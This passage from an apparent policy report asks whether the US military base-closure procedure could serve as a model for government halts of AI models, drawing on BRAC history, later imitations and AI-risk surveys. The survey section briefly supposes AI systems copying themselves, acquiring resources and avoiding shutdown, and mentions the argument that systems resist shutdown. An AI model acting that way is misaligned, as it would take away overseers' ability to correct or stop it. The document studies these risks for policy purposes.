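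The auditors had exposed a weakness, and the commission had questioned the responsible officer in public. In 1988, by contrast, commissioner Thomas Eagleton could only complain in the final report that the Navy had been "stonewalling". About 150 members of Congress testified in 1991 as the commission travelled around the country. At least one commissioner visited every base on the list, and 57 of the commission's 76 votes were unanimous, according to Schwalbe. The commission kept open four bases that Cheney had wanted to close and reduced two others instead of closing them.

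Pat Schroeder, who led the fight against the 1991 list, argued that the hearings should have been closed so that whistleblowers could come forward. Gallis suspected she really wanted room for private deals, and he thought open hearings were one of the commission's few defenses against charges of favoritism.

Defense Department and commission officials later told GAO that the rounds had succeeded because of the independent commission, the published criteria, the certified data, the all-or-nothing choice and the tight deadlines. The department's Inspector General and the services' own auditors also began checking the figures. Even so, the analysis was never very good. GAO's *Military Bases*, a review of the 1993 choices, found that the Navy had sometimes proposed closing a base while keeping others of lower military value, and it called the Secretary's oversight weak. Congress accepted the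 1993 list anyway. Members seem to have cared less about whether the process had faults than about whether outsiders could find and publish them.

The courts stayed out of the process. Opponents of a closure sued, claiming that the commission had used improper criteria and met the Navy in private, and Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania argued their case before the Supreme Court. In 1994 the justices ruled unanimously against them because the law on judicial review covers decisions by agencies, and the President, who made the final decision, is not an agency. Four justices added that Congress had designed the procedure to stop itself from changing individual parts of the package and could not have meant to let judges do it. Specter then proposed a law allowing some lawsuits, but the Senate set it aside after opponents warned that almost every disappointed town would sue. The towns were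 suing over government property, whereas an AI developer that lost a model to a government order would be defending its own.

These safeguards applied to a list from an agency that wanted closures. The Defense Department owned the bases and the records, could order its officials to certify their figures, and expected to spend the savings on other things. It asked for more rounds after the first four. Most of its choices survived review. In 1993 the commission added 70 bases for study but in the end made few changes to the department's list, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

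The process worked less well in the parts of the department that were less willing. The services resisted any consolidation that would move work to another service's base, and GAO blamed them for missed savings in repair depots, laboratories and hospitals. Schwalbe writes that the services had also arranged beforehand to take turns taking the largest losses. The Air Force lost the most bases in 1991 (14), the Navy in 1993 (17) and the Army in 1995 (10).

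The AI companies that would lose from a halt also hold most of the information about their models. The base-closing rounds have no real parallel, though the Navy's behavior in 1991 suggests how a reluctant supplier of data might act. The rounds do show what happened when the commission went further than the Defense Department wanted, as it did in 1995.

### McClellan and Kelly

In 1995 the Air Force had five aircraft repair depots, most working at about half capacity. It proposed to keep all five and give each less work. In May the commission decided to consider all five for closure. On June 22 it began its final votes, and it chose to close the two with the lowest efficiency ratings, at McClellan Air Force Base near Sacramento and Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio. Mayer puts the civilian job losses at about 11,000 at McClellan and 12,000 at Kelly, the largest from any closures in the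 four rounds. California and Texas were also expected to be important in the 1996 presidential election. For the first time, a commission had recommended more savings than the administration had proposed.

Under the Act, President Clinton could save the two depots only by rejecting the whole list, and the White House hinted that he might. California's senators urged him to, while several Republican congressmen said that rejecting it would damage the integrity of the process. In early July the Defense Department offered an alternative called "privatization in place". The bases would officially close, but private contractors would take over the repair work in the same buildings and keep most of the workers. The department had done this on a smaller scale after the 1993 round, at Newark Air Force Base in Ohio.

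Clinton approved the list on July 13. In his message to Congress he complained that California had borne about half the defense job losses of the earlier rounds, although it had only about 15% of the military workforce. He also said he would regard any attempt by Congress to restrict the privatization as a violation of the base-closure law. Representative James Hansen said the privatization plan itself appeared to break the law. The commission had closed two depots so that the other three could fill their unused capacity, and critics objected that contractors working at Kelly and McClellan would prevent that.

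The House committee rejected Tejeda's resolution 43 to 10, and on September 8 the full House voted it down 343 to 75. Floyd Spence, the committee's Republican chairman, told the House that presidential politics had plainly governed the White House's handling of the list, but he did not want to lose the other closures. In October 1996, shortly before the election, Clinton told workers at Kelly that the base would keep its jobs for five more years and that more than two-thirds of them would remain after eight.

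Congress then took up the dispute in ordinary legislation, where members could bargain as they liked. In 1997 members from districts with depots got the House to bar contractors from working at Kelly or McClellan unless the three remaining depots were at least 80% busy. The depots were below that level, so the rule would have ended the plan. Clinton threatened a veto, and Congress settled for letting contractors and government depots compete for the work. In April 1998 someone leaked a memo by the acting Secretary of the Air Force, Whitten Peters, describing unusual White House interest in having Lockheed Martin bid for the Sacramento work and do it in California. Lockheed Martin bid but lost to a team that included the government depot in Utah. Representative Norman Sisisky told Peters at a hearing that the memo had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of new rounds.

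Congress voted down the Defense Department's requests for more rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999. Mayer and Schwalbe both think resentment over the depots was a large part of the reason. But earlier rounds had also closed the obviously useless bases, and the deficits that pushed Congress to act in 1988 had turned into a forecast surplus, so further closures were politically harder for members and offered less in return. The record doesn't show how much each of these causes mattered.

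Both depots had closed by 2001, according to Schwalbe, so in the end the commission's decision held. The all-or-nothing rule also bound Clinton, who did not reject the list. But the rule covered only the decision to close, and he still controlled how the Defense Department carried it out. Condition 2 therefore needs a President who still wants the result after approving it. In 1995, about 23,000 civilian jobs in two large states were enough to put that in doubt.

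### The 2005 round

Congress authorized another round in December 2001, without the shortage of money and shrinking force that had helped the earlier rounds. Defense budgets were growing, and the country was soon fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to use the round for "transformation", which meant rearranging bases to suit new kinds of warfare and getting the services to share more facilities.

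The 2005 round cost about $35 billion instead of the $21 billion first estimated. *BRAC's Long, Hard Slog* (Scully 2015) reports that John Conger, the Pentagon official responsible for bases, later had his staff review each decision. They found that about half the decisions saved little or nothing, or took many years to produce savings. Together these cost $29 billion and saved $1 billion a year, so they would take 29 years to pay for themselves. The other half cost $6 billion and saved $3 billion a year, so they would take two years.

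Condition 5, a narrow choice on a common measure, had weakened because the value of "transformation" is hard to measure. The department set no target for reducing surplus capacity. It also bundled many closures and moves into single recommendations without listing the cost of each, which GAO said made the savings hard to see. The commission attached conditions to some recommendations, so what happened to those bases would depend on later events, after Congress had lost its chance to object. GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) found that most parts of the department had never measured whether the round met its goals.

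Charles Battaglia, the commission's executive director, told Scully that four months had been too short and had led to some rushed decisions. The department made this worse by not checking its data for classified material in time, which delayed the commission's work. In 1997 GAO had estimated that a good round could need up to 18 months of preparation, though the officials it interviewed praised the tight deadlines. Long preparation and tight deadlines are compatible if most of the work is done before the deadlines start to run.

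The House still voted almost four to one against rejecting the 2005 list. A package that takes effect unless Congress rejects it can evidently survive even when its purpose has become vague and its savings doubtful, so these votes are weak evidence of whether the decisions were good. The $35 billion cost did affect later decisions, because members cited it whenever the Pentagon asked for another round, and Congress has authorized none since 2005.

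### Towns and voters

Condition 3 is that losses should be local and bearable. The first four rounds eliminated about 107,000 civilian defense jobs over roughly 12 years, according to GAO's 1997 estimate, and a federal placement program found other government work for more than 23,000 of the people affected. RAND, a research institute, studied several California communities that had lost bases. Its 1996 report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that some had suffered but that the effects were "not nearly as severe as forecasted". The burden fell more on individual workers and firms than on whole towns. In 2005 GAO found that most communities around closed bases compared well with the national averages for unemployment and income growth.

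Comparing towns with national averages cannot show how a town would have done if it had kept its base, and towns differ a great deal. A large city can absorb a shipyard's workers far more easily than a small one. According to a later Congressional Research Service report on the social and economic effects of closures, rural areas can be hit harder and recover more slowly.

Hadwiger studied how closures affected incumbents in the 1990 election. Twenty members who had lost a base or much of its staff faced a challenger for their House seats, and 19 won, about the national rate. He then compared members who had faced a major-party opponent in both 1988 and 1990. The winning margin shrank for 15 of the 19 who had lost a base, and for 182 of the 259 who had not. If losing a base made no difference, the margin would have shrunk for about 13 of the 19, so chance could easily explain the gap. On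 average, the members with closures did about 2 points worse than the others, or 1.5 points worse excluding members first elected in 1988.

Those numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Hadwiger did not control for campaign spending or for the quality of the challengers, and none of the bases had actually closed by election day. But the results were far from the electoral disaster that members had predicted. Challengers seldom emphasized the closures, and one incumbent, Tom McMillen of Maryland, campaigned on having helped turn part of Fort Meade into a park.

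Evidence from abroad is less comforting. In *Local Political Economy of Foreign Military Withdrawal*, Krumins and Zhukov (2026) found a political backlash in the parts of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania where Soviet bases closed after 1991, which they attribute to lost jobs and falling population. These closures came as the Soviet Union was breaking up, so they are a poor guide to what American voters would do, but they suggest that voters' tolerance of a closure has limits.

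### Did the procedure keep politics out?

Towns learned to fight for their bases. In 1995 local governments and community groups in southern California spent close to $1 million on lobbying the commission. Long Beach and Los Angeles spent at least $230,000 of their own money defending the Long Beach shipyard but failed to save it. By then cities and states were hiring Washington consultants between rounds to prepare for future closure lists. Some of the expertise came from people who had worked on the process, such as Battaglia, who went on to lobby for the Principi Group, a firm that specializes in base closures.

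Political pressure sometimes seems to have worked. Schwalbe, drawing on research by Richard Bernardi, describes a contest between McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey and Plattsburgh in New York. The Air Force wanted to close McGuire, which needed new runways and lay under crowded airspace. New Jersey's members of Congress lobbied the commission, whose chairman, James Courter, had represented the state in the House. Late in the process Courter made location the deciding factor, which favored McGuire. Bernardi argued that nobody could expect the losing side to see a former New Jersey congressman as independent, though he did not claim to prove that Courter was biased. In 2005 the commission removed Cannon and Ellsworth air bases from the closure list after their congressional delegations campaigned hard for them. Battaglia later said the commission probably should have closed Cannon.

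Cases like these may be exceptions, but a statistical study can test whether they form a pattern. In *The impact of political factors on military base closures*, Beaulier, Hall and Lynch (2011) used data from the 2005 round to examine whether the usual political influences affected which bases closed or shrank, and found no evidence that they did. This finding is the best support for the view that the procedure insulated the choice of bases from politics.

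But it covers only one round, and 24 major closures are too few to give a statistical test much chance of detecting a modest effect. One would also expect this result if every threatened town lobbied about equally hard, because lobbying would then not predict which bases survived even if it influenced the commissioners. And data on which bases closed could not reveal bargains like the one the services made over taking turns.

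*The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*, an article in the *Eastern Economic Journal*, agrees that the procedure limited political influence over the choice of bases. It argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what happens after a closure, when officials decide what to do with the property and local interests compete for favors. The 1995 dispute also arose at that stage. Once the list was final, politicians fought over contracts and jobs instead.

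## Comparisons: the procedure in other fields and in earlier emergencies

Congress has passed laws that borrow from the base-closure procedure for veterans' hospitals, Medicare payments and surplus federal buildings. Brito warned that many proposed imitations copied little more than a commission and a fast vote. The three laws each met some of the seven conditions and missed others. None had to work quickly, so they provide little evidence about emergencies. Votes in 2009, 2011 and 2019 provide better evidence, because in each case Congress could block an urgent decision only by passing a resolution against it.

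### Veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had already tried to reorganize its hospitals without an all-or-nothing vote. An independent commission reviewed the department's plan in 2003, and Secretary Anthony Principi announced the final version in 2004. Principi, who went on to chair the 2005 base-closure commission, told a House hearing in 2017 that some of the new hospitals and clinics had gone ahead but most of the closures and changes had not. He said this was because Congress did not have to accept or reject the plan as a whole. *Veterans Affairs Asset and Infrastructure Review Act* (Hatch 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, quotes this testimony and describes the law that followed.

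Under that law, which Congress passed in 2018, the Secretary would publish criteria, study the demand for care in each region and draw up a list of hospitals to build, modernize or close. Nine commissioners would hold hearings and could change the list in limited circumstances. The President and Congress would then have to accept or reject the list as a whole, as they do with base closures.

The President was supposed to nominate the commissioners by May 31, 2021, eight months before the list was due, and the Senate had to approve them. President Biden named the first eight in the spring of 2022 and the ninth in June. By then Secretary Denis McDonough had published his list. According to Marine Corps Times' *VA's hospital closure commission won't move ahead* (2022), the list would have closed or completely rebuilt 35 medical centers in 21 states, added 14 major hospitals, and changed something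 in every state.

On June 27, seven Democratic and five Republican senators announced that they would not let the process go forward. One of them, Jon Tester, chaired the committee that had to hold the confirmation hearings, and he did not intend to schedule any. The next month, the House voted to move the commission's $5 million to programs for homeless veterans (Government Executive, 2022).

The disapproval default never came into play. A single committee chairman could block the list at the start, without the veto override that opponents might have needed at the end. The late nominations made this much more tempting, because senators had already read the list when they were deciding on the commissioners. In 2005, by contrast, the base-closure commissioners took office six weeks before the Secretary of Defense published his list.

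When Congress adopted the procedure in 2018, nobody knew which hospitals would close, so condition 4 held. It failed later, while a few senators could still easily end the process. The losers probably need to stay unknown until it is too late to end the process that easily, which is a stricter requirement than the theory implies.

Several other conditions were also missing, including real agreement that losses had to be imposed (condition 1). Mike Bost, a Republican on the House veterans' committee, complained that the senators were refusing to carry out a duty under a law that both parties and every major veterans' group had supported. The parties had different reasons for supporting it, though. Conservatives expected it to cut waste and move more care to private hospitals, while Democratic leaders insisted that it could also expand the VA. The Secretary's plan would have added 80 medical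 buildings overall, which disappointed people who wanted a smaller department, but it still threatened enough hospitals to alarm others.

Democrats also complained that much of the data came from before the pandemic (condition 6), and the commissioners would have had less than a year to review the list (condition 7). Hatch also points out that base closures met the government's own need for bases that suited the armed forces, whereas the hospital list had to meet the needs and preferences of veterans and their communities (condition 5). Hospitals are harder to rank when patients' preferences count.

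### Medicare payments

The Independent Payment Advisory Board was part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law. Its 15 members were to limit the growth of spending on Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would compare the expected growth in spending per patient, averaged over five years, with a target based on inflation. If spending was growing too fast, the actuary would set an amount to save and the board would propose how to save it. The board could not ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits, so the obvious way to save was to cut payments to doctors, insurers and other suppliers.

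The board's proposal would take effect automatically unless Congress replaced it. Congress could amend the proposal, which it could not do with a base-closure list, but only if the new version saved at least as much. The law also tried to stop Congress from reducing the savings through other bills, and required 60 votes in the Senate to waive that rule. If the board did not exist or failed to act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to write the cuts instead. Senators later blocked the veterans' commission by refusing to confirm its nominees, but doing the same to this board would not have prevented the cuts.

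None of this was ever used. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains that no President nominated any members because spending never grew fast enough to require cuts. In 2016 the actuary expected spending to exceed the target in 2017, but a year later he moved the date to 2021. The House voted in 2013, 2015 and 2017 to switch off the special rules for considering the board's proposals. In November 2017 it voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump signed the repeal into law on February 9, 2018, as part of a budget deal.

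The board failed mainly because of condition 3, since doctors practice in every congressional district and have national organizations to defend their incomes. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018), from a journal on managed care, describes almost universal opposition from the medical world. The board did have a common measure and a narrow task, with a target in dollars, a short list of things it could cut, and years to prepare, so conditions 5 and 7 were closer to being met than they were for the hospitals.

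Doctors also knew in advance that they would be among the losers (condition 4). The law exempted hospitals and some other providers from the board's cuts until 2020. In *Final Government Funding Bill Includes Several ASA Priorities* (2018), the American Society of Anesthesiologists welcomed the repeal and complained that the cuts would have fallen disproportionately on physicians. The expected benefit to any one person was small. Before the law passed, Congress's budget office estimated that the board would save $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, or about $60 a year for each Medicare patient.

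Agreement about the goal did not help much either. Axios' *Congress keeps undoing its own efforts to control health care costs* (2018) lists the repeal among several bipartisan retreats from cost control, and remarks that everyone wants to control costs until it is time to do it. Members of Congress had said similar things about military bases, but each base had only one or two strong defenders in the House, whereas every member had doctors as constituents.

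A law that waits for a trigger is hard to defend because its opponents can organize as soon as it passes, but nobody benefits from it until the trigger is met. By 2017 the budget office expected repeal to cost $17.5 billion over the following ten years, though it called the estimate very uncertain, and no patient or taxpayer could point to anything the board had done for them. Supporters of a law that let officials halt AI training after a specified event would have the same problem, since they would have to defend it through years in which the event had not happened and the law appeared to do nothing.

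### Federal buildings

The Public Buildings Reform Board, which Congress created in 2016, has lasted longer than either of the other two. It recommends surplus civilian buildings for quick sale. *The Federal Assets Sale and Transfer Act* (Hatch 2022) describes how its procedure differs from base closure. The President appoints five to seven members, and only the chair needs Senate approval. The White House budget office, rather than Congress, accepts or rejects the list. If the office does not respond within 30 days, the list fails and the round ends, whereas under a disapproval default the list would take effect.

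The board sent its first list of 14 properties in October 2019. The budget office rejected it for lack of information and approved a revised list of 12 in January 2020. The revised list included a federal archive in Seattle with records of the region's Native American tribes and of Chinese immigration. On the day of the approval, members of Congress from Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Alaska protested that the board had not consulted the tribes. Washington State, Oregon, 29 tribes and several community groups later sued. A federal judge stopped the sale in February 2021, although the Act bars courts from reviewing sales on an approved list. Two months later the budget office withdrew its approval, and the archive stayed in Seattle.

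A base-closure list could not have lost just one entry this way. The archive's defenders also differed from a town trying to keep its base because they lived across four states and cared more about access to irreplaceable records than about local jobs.

The board sent its next list, of 15 properties, to the budget office in December 2021. The office rejected it in January 2022. A board member resigned six days later, leaving the board without the five members it needed to send a revised list, and the round ended. In May 2025 the Trump White House approved another list, of 11 buildings, including the Energy Department's headquarters. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the board had only one staff member by then.

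Its results are real but small. By August 2026 the government had sold 14 of the 23 properties on the approved lists for about $576 million, according to GAO's *Federal Real Property*. For comparison, federal agencies owned 12,679 vacant buildings in 2020. The Public Buildings Reform Board's *Holifield Building Sale Completes Disposal of PBRB High Value Asset Recommendations* (2026) puts proceeds from the first list at $533.9 million. That is within the $500 million to $750 million range the law set for the list's value, but the sales took more than six years. The proceeds were supposed to pay for later sales, but Congress has to release the money each time and released none from 2023 to 2025.

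Most of the conditions held. Few people defend an empty office block, the losses are usually local, and sale price provides a common measure. Condition 6 was weak because the board found the government's property records too inaccurate and incomplete to base its choices on. Condition 2 held under some presidents but not others. Poor data seems to have limited how much the board achieved, while an unwilling administration could stop a round. The board may also have survived because it threatened too little for anyone to try to abolish it.

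### Three urgent decisions

The next table shows five attempts by Congress to block an urgent decision under a disapproval rule. In all five cases, the House voted to block the decision, but it still took effect.

| Decision | House vote to block (for–against) | Senate vote to block (for–against) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 billion for the bank rescue, January 2009 | 270–155 | 42–52 | Treasury got the money |
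| $500 billion more federal borrowing, September 2011 | 232–186 | 45–52 | Debt limit rose |
| $1.2 trillion more federal borrowing, January 2012 | 239–176 | 44–52 | Debt limit rose |
| Border emergency, February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Veto; House override failed, 248–181 |
| Border emergency, September–October 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Veto; Senate override failed, 53–36 |

The bank rescue is the best example of speed. In October 2008, after the House defeated a first version, Congress approved $700 billion to stabilize the financial system but held back half of it. To get the second half, the President had to send Congress a request, and the Treasury could start spending after 15 days unless both houses passed a resolution against the request. President Bush sent it on January 12, 2009, on behalf of Obama, who would take office eight days later. Obama promised to veto any resolution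 denying him the money, according to CNNMoney's *Senate vote fails, Obama gets $350B* (2009).

The Senate rejected the resolution that Thursday, which settled the matter. The House voted a week later to deny the money, and The Washington Times (2009) called it "a vote without impact". One member told the House he thought a drafting error had left it to vote on a question the Senate had already decided (Congressional Record, 2009).

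The decisive vote in 2009 came three days after the request, compared with about six months for Congress and the President to finish with a base-closure list. But Congress had agreed on the fund's size and purpose three months earlier and only had to say yes or no to the rest of it. The vote supports the idea that officials can act quickly if they have done most of the work in advance.

It also shows that bargaining can continue even when a package cannot be amended. Obama and his advisers appealed to senators directly, and The Washington Times (2009) reported that he won the vote after promising help for homeowners facing foreclosure and limits on how he would use the money. Those promises concerned what he would do after the vote, the same stage at which President Clinton had tried to save the jobs at Kelly and McClellan. The parties still divided sharply, with only six of the 41 Republican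 senators voting to release the money, according to Roll Call's *Senate Approves Remaining $350 Billion in Bailout Funding* (2009).

The rescue gave money to powerful firms and left taxpayers with the risk, so the best-organized interests had reason to support the President. In an AI halt, the best-organized interests would lose money.

The debt-limit votes came closest to giving members of Congress the political cover that base closure did. In the summer of 2011 the government was about to reach its legal borrowing limit. Most leaders of both parties wanted to avoid a default, but many Republicans had promised voters that they would oppose more debt. The Budget Control Act, which President Obama signed on August 2, let him raise the limit in steps. After an initial $400 billion increase, Congress had 50 days to disapprove the next $500 billion and 15 days to disapprove a final $1.2 trillion,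 and Obama could veto either disapproval.

The House had passed the Act by 269 votes to 161. Six weeks later, it voted 232 to 186 against the first increase that the Act allowed it to block. The House has 435 members, so at least 66 voted both for the Act and against the increase. Some may have changed their minds or wanted the Act for its spending cuts. But the Senate had already rejected the resolution to block the increase, so House members could oppose the increase without any risk of stopping it. Senator Gramm had described the same trick when he imagined lying down in front of the bulldozers.

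This rule worked because enough members wanted the result and only wished to avoid the blame for it. A member who thinks an AI system is harmless would vote against the halt because he doesn't want it.

The border emergency shows what happens when members of Congress do want to overturn a President's decision. On February 15, 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency at the Mexican border so that he could spend military construction money on a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration takes effect at once. The Act originally allowed the two houses to end an emergency by themselves, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overrule the executive without presenting its decision to the President. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

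Both houses passed such a resolution within a month. Twelve Republican senators voted for it, Trump vetoed it, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. In September the Defense Department named the 127 military construction projects that would lose $3.6 billion to the wall. When the Senate voted again later that month, 11 Republicans voted to end the emergency, one fewer than in March. More Republicans from the affected states should have done so if local losses had mattered most. Party loyalty seems to have outweighed the lost projects, which is Robyn's point about disputes that cut across districts.

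The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office, January 20, 2021. It had continued for almost two years even though there was no agreement that an emergency existed (condition 1) and majorities in both houses opposed it (half of condition 2). A disapproval default can therefore keep an emergency measure in force as long as the President wants it, even when the threat is disputed, but it doesn't stop him or his successor from ending the measure.

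For AI, the default would therefore strengthen whatever the President had already decided to do. If the law let him suspend a dangerous model unless Congress objected, he could keep the suspension in place even if most members opposed it. If it let him exempt a favored company from a halt on the same terms, the default would protect that exemption too. If he refused to act against a model, Congress would have nothing to disapprove.

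### Which conditions look necessary

The six cases most strongly support the need for a willing President (part of condition 2). The buildings board stalled when the White House rejected its list, and each of the three urgent decisions went ahead because the President wanted it and Congress did not have enough votes to stop him. The three copies also give some support to condition 3. Of the two that Congress killed, one threatened hospitals in many states and the other threatened doctors everywhere, while the one that lasted sold a few buildings at a time.

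Agreement that losses must be imposed seems necessary when Congress has to maintain a procedure for several years, but not when a President is ready to defend a single decision with a veto. The Medicare board was abolished despite having a common measure, and bad data did not end the buildings board, so conditions 5 and 6 may affect the quality of the decisions more than whether the procedure survives. Time mattered less in 2009 than in base closure because Congress had settled the main terms beforehand.

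Six cases cannot prove any of this. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, and they leave out the many proposals that Congress never adopted, where the missing conditions may have been different. Several conditions failed together in the veterans' case, so nobody can tell whether the commission would have survived if Biden had nominated its members on time. The Medicare board never proposed a cut, so its history is evidence about repeal but not about how such a board would have worked. The House votes of 2009 and 2011 are poor evidence of what members wanted, because the Senate had already decided the outcome.

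The cases also differ from AI emergencies in what the government was doing. It was selling or closing its own property, setting its own payments, or borrowing and spending public money. Officials in these cases never ordered a private company to switch off its main product because of a danger the company denied.

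## Surveys and experiments: is there agreement on the threat?

The base-closure procedure depended on agreement in Congress that some bases had to close. Similar agreement on AI would have to cover three claims: that advanced AI is dangerous, that the government should have the power to stop it, and that a particular halt would do more good than harm now. A person can accept the first two claims and still oppose every proposed halt. Broad support for regulating AI is therefore weak evidence that a halt would pass.

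### What researchers and forecasters believe

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Respondents received different versions of the question about extinction. One version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. Many researchers evidently had no settled number in mind, because losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome and so cannot be more likely than the outcome itself.

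Their answers also varied widely. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The average estimates ranged from 14% to 19%, well above the medians, because a minority gave very high numbers. Still, about two-thirds of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. About 70% wanted safety research to be given higher priority, but respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

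Estimates of timing depend just as much on the question. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies expert predictions, asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

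Those dates are weak evidence about whether an emergency could happen sooner, because a model could help someone break into a power company's network before it can match professionals in every office job.

### Why argument has not closed the gap

In 2022 FRI ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent several months predicting threats to humanity. They worked in teams, read each other's reasons, and earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but the two groups' forecasts moved little closer together. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

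FRI then tried a smaller and more intensive version. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, and had them read, argue and forecast together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery, fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the skeptical group. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the result shows how far apart informed people can be but doesn't measure how far apart they usually are. Still, the gap between the groups is far larger than the factor of 20 that split the legislature in the earlier invented example of an AI halt.

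The groups also looked for a future event that would settle the matter. The best candidate was a finding before 2030, by an organization that tests AI models, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would have narrowed the gap by only about 1.2 percentage points on average, or roughly 5% of it. That average includes the outcome the skeptics thought more likely, in which nobody makes such a finding and few people change their minds. An actual finding might change minds much more. This could help a law that lets officials act only after a specified event, but the skeptics would have to accept the law before the event.

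Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or a severe decline in human well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, close to the worried group's 40%. Someone who expects the danger to arrive slowly has reason to support building a way to shut AI systems down, but little reason to support using it this year.

Shared evidence has not settled the question either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), FRI checked its 2022 forecasts against what had happened since. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more so. But people who made better short-term forecasts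 did not hold systematically different views about long-term risk, so the results gave neither side much reason to defer to the other.

Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that they tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The least worried specialists were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might seek them out, and we can't tell which from one survey. However, FRI's skeptics barely changed their views after spending weeks on the arguments.

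People who give very different probabilities of extinction could still agree on a halt, because the possible loss is so large. A 0.12% chance of extinction, in a world of about 8 billion people, amounts to nearly 10 million expected deaths. A halt that removed even a hundredth of that risk would save almost 100,000 lives on average, so a skeptic could consistently support it. But he might also object that a halt of a few months would not reduce the risk at all, or that a number as small as 0.12% is too unreliable to multiply by 8 billion. The dispute would then be about whether the halt works, and these surveys did not measure agreement on that.

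### What the public thinks of the risk

The public is less divided than the experts about whether to worry, partly because pollsters ask simpler questions. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share who thought AI was moving too fast had been about the same in February, at 63% (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

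Polls differ on how far apart the parties are. In early June YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll the shares were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. President Trump had been arguing against a slowdown by then, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the difference between the polls could also come from their different samples and questions. Base closure worked partly because the local disputes did not reflect a dispute between the parties, so it matters which explanation is right.

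In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes its writers' own August survey of 1,000 adults, which asked about the data centers that house AI computers. Republicans were the most divided group on both questions.

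| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, June 2026) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Opposed to data centers in their community (Talking Points Memo, August 2026) | 76% | 67% | 52% |

People who agree that AI is risky may have different risks in mind. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control as their greater worry. In the August survey, opponents of data centers most often mentioned the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), and only 13% expressed general distrust of AI and its industry. Voters who fear for their jobs or water supply may want strict rules for AI but see no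 point in an order against a model that had tried to copy itself.

Closing a base saved the same money whatever reason a member of Congress had for supporting it, but which measure would help with AI depends on why people are worried about it. A tax on electricity use would satisfy one voter and protection against layoffs would satisfy another, but a halt to training might satisfy neither.

Respondents to the September poll also did not have to give anything up to say that AI is moving too fast. Most rated economic growth as highly important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

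### Support for a power to stop AI

When the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced it in July 2026, they cited polling by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) reports that 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, supported requiring what the sponsors call "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The press release does not give the poll's question, sample size or date, so readers cannot tell whether respondents heard any argument against the idea or were told who would order a shutdown.

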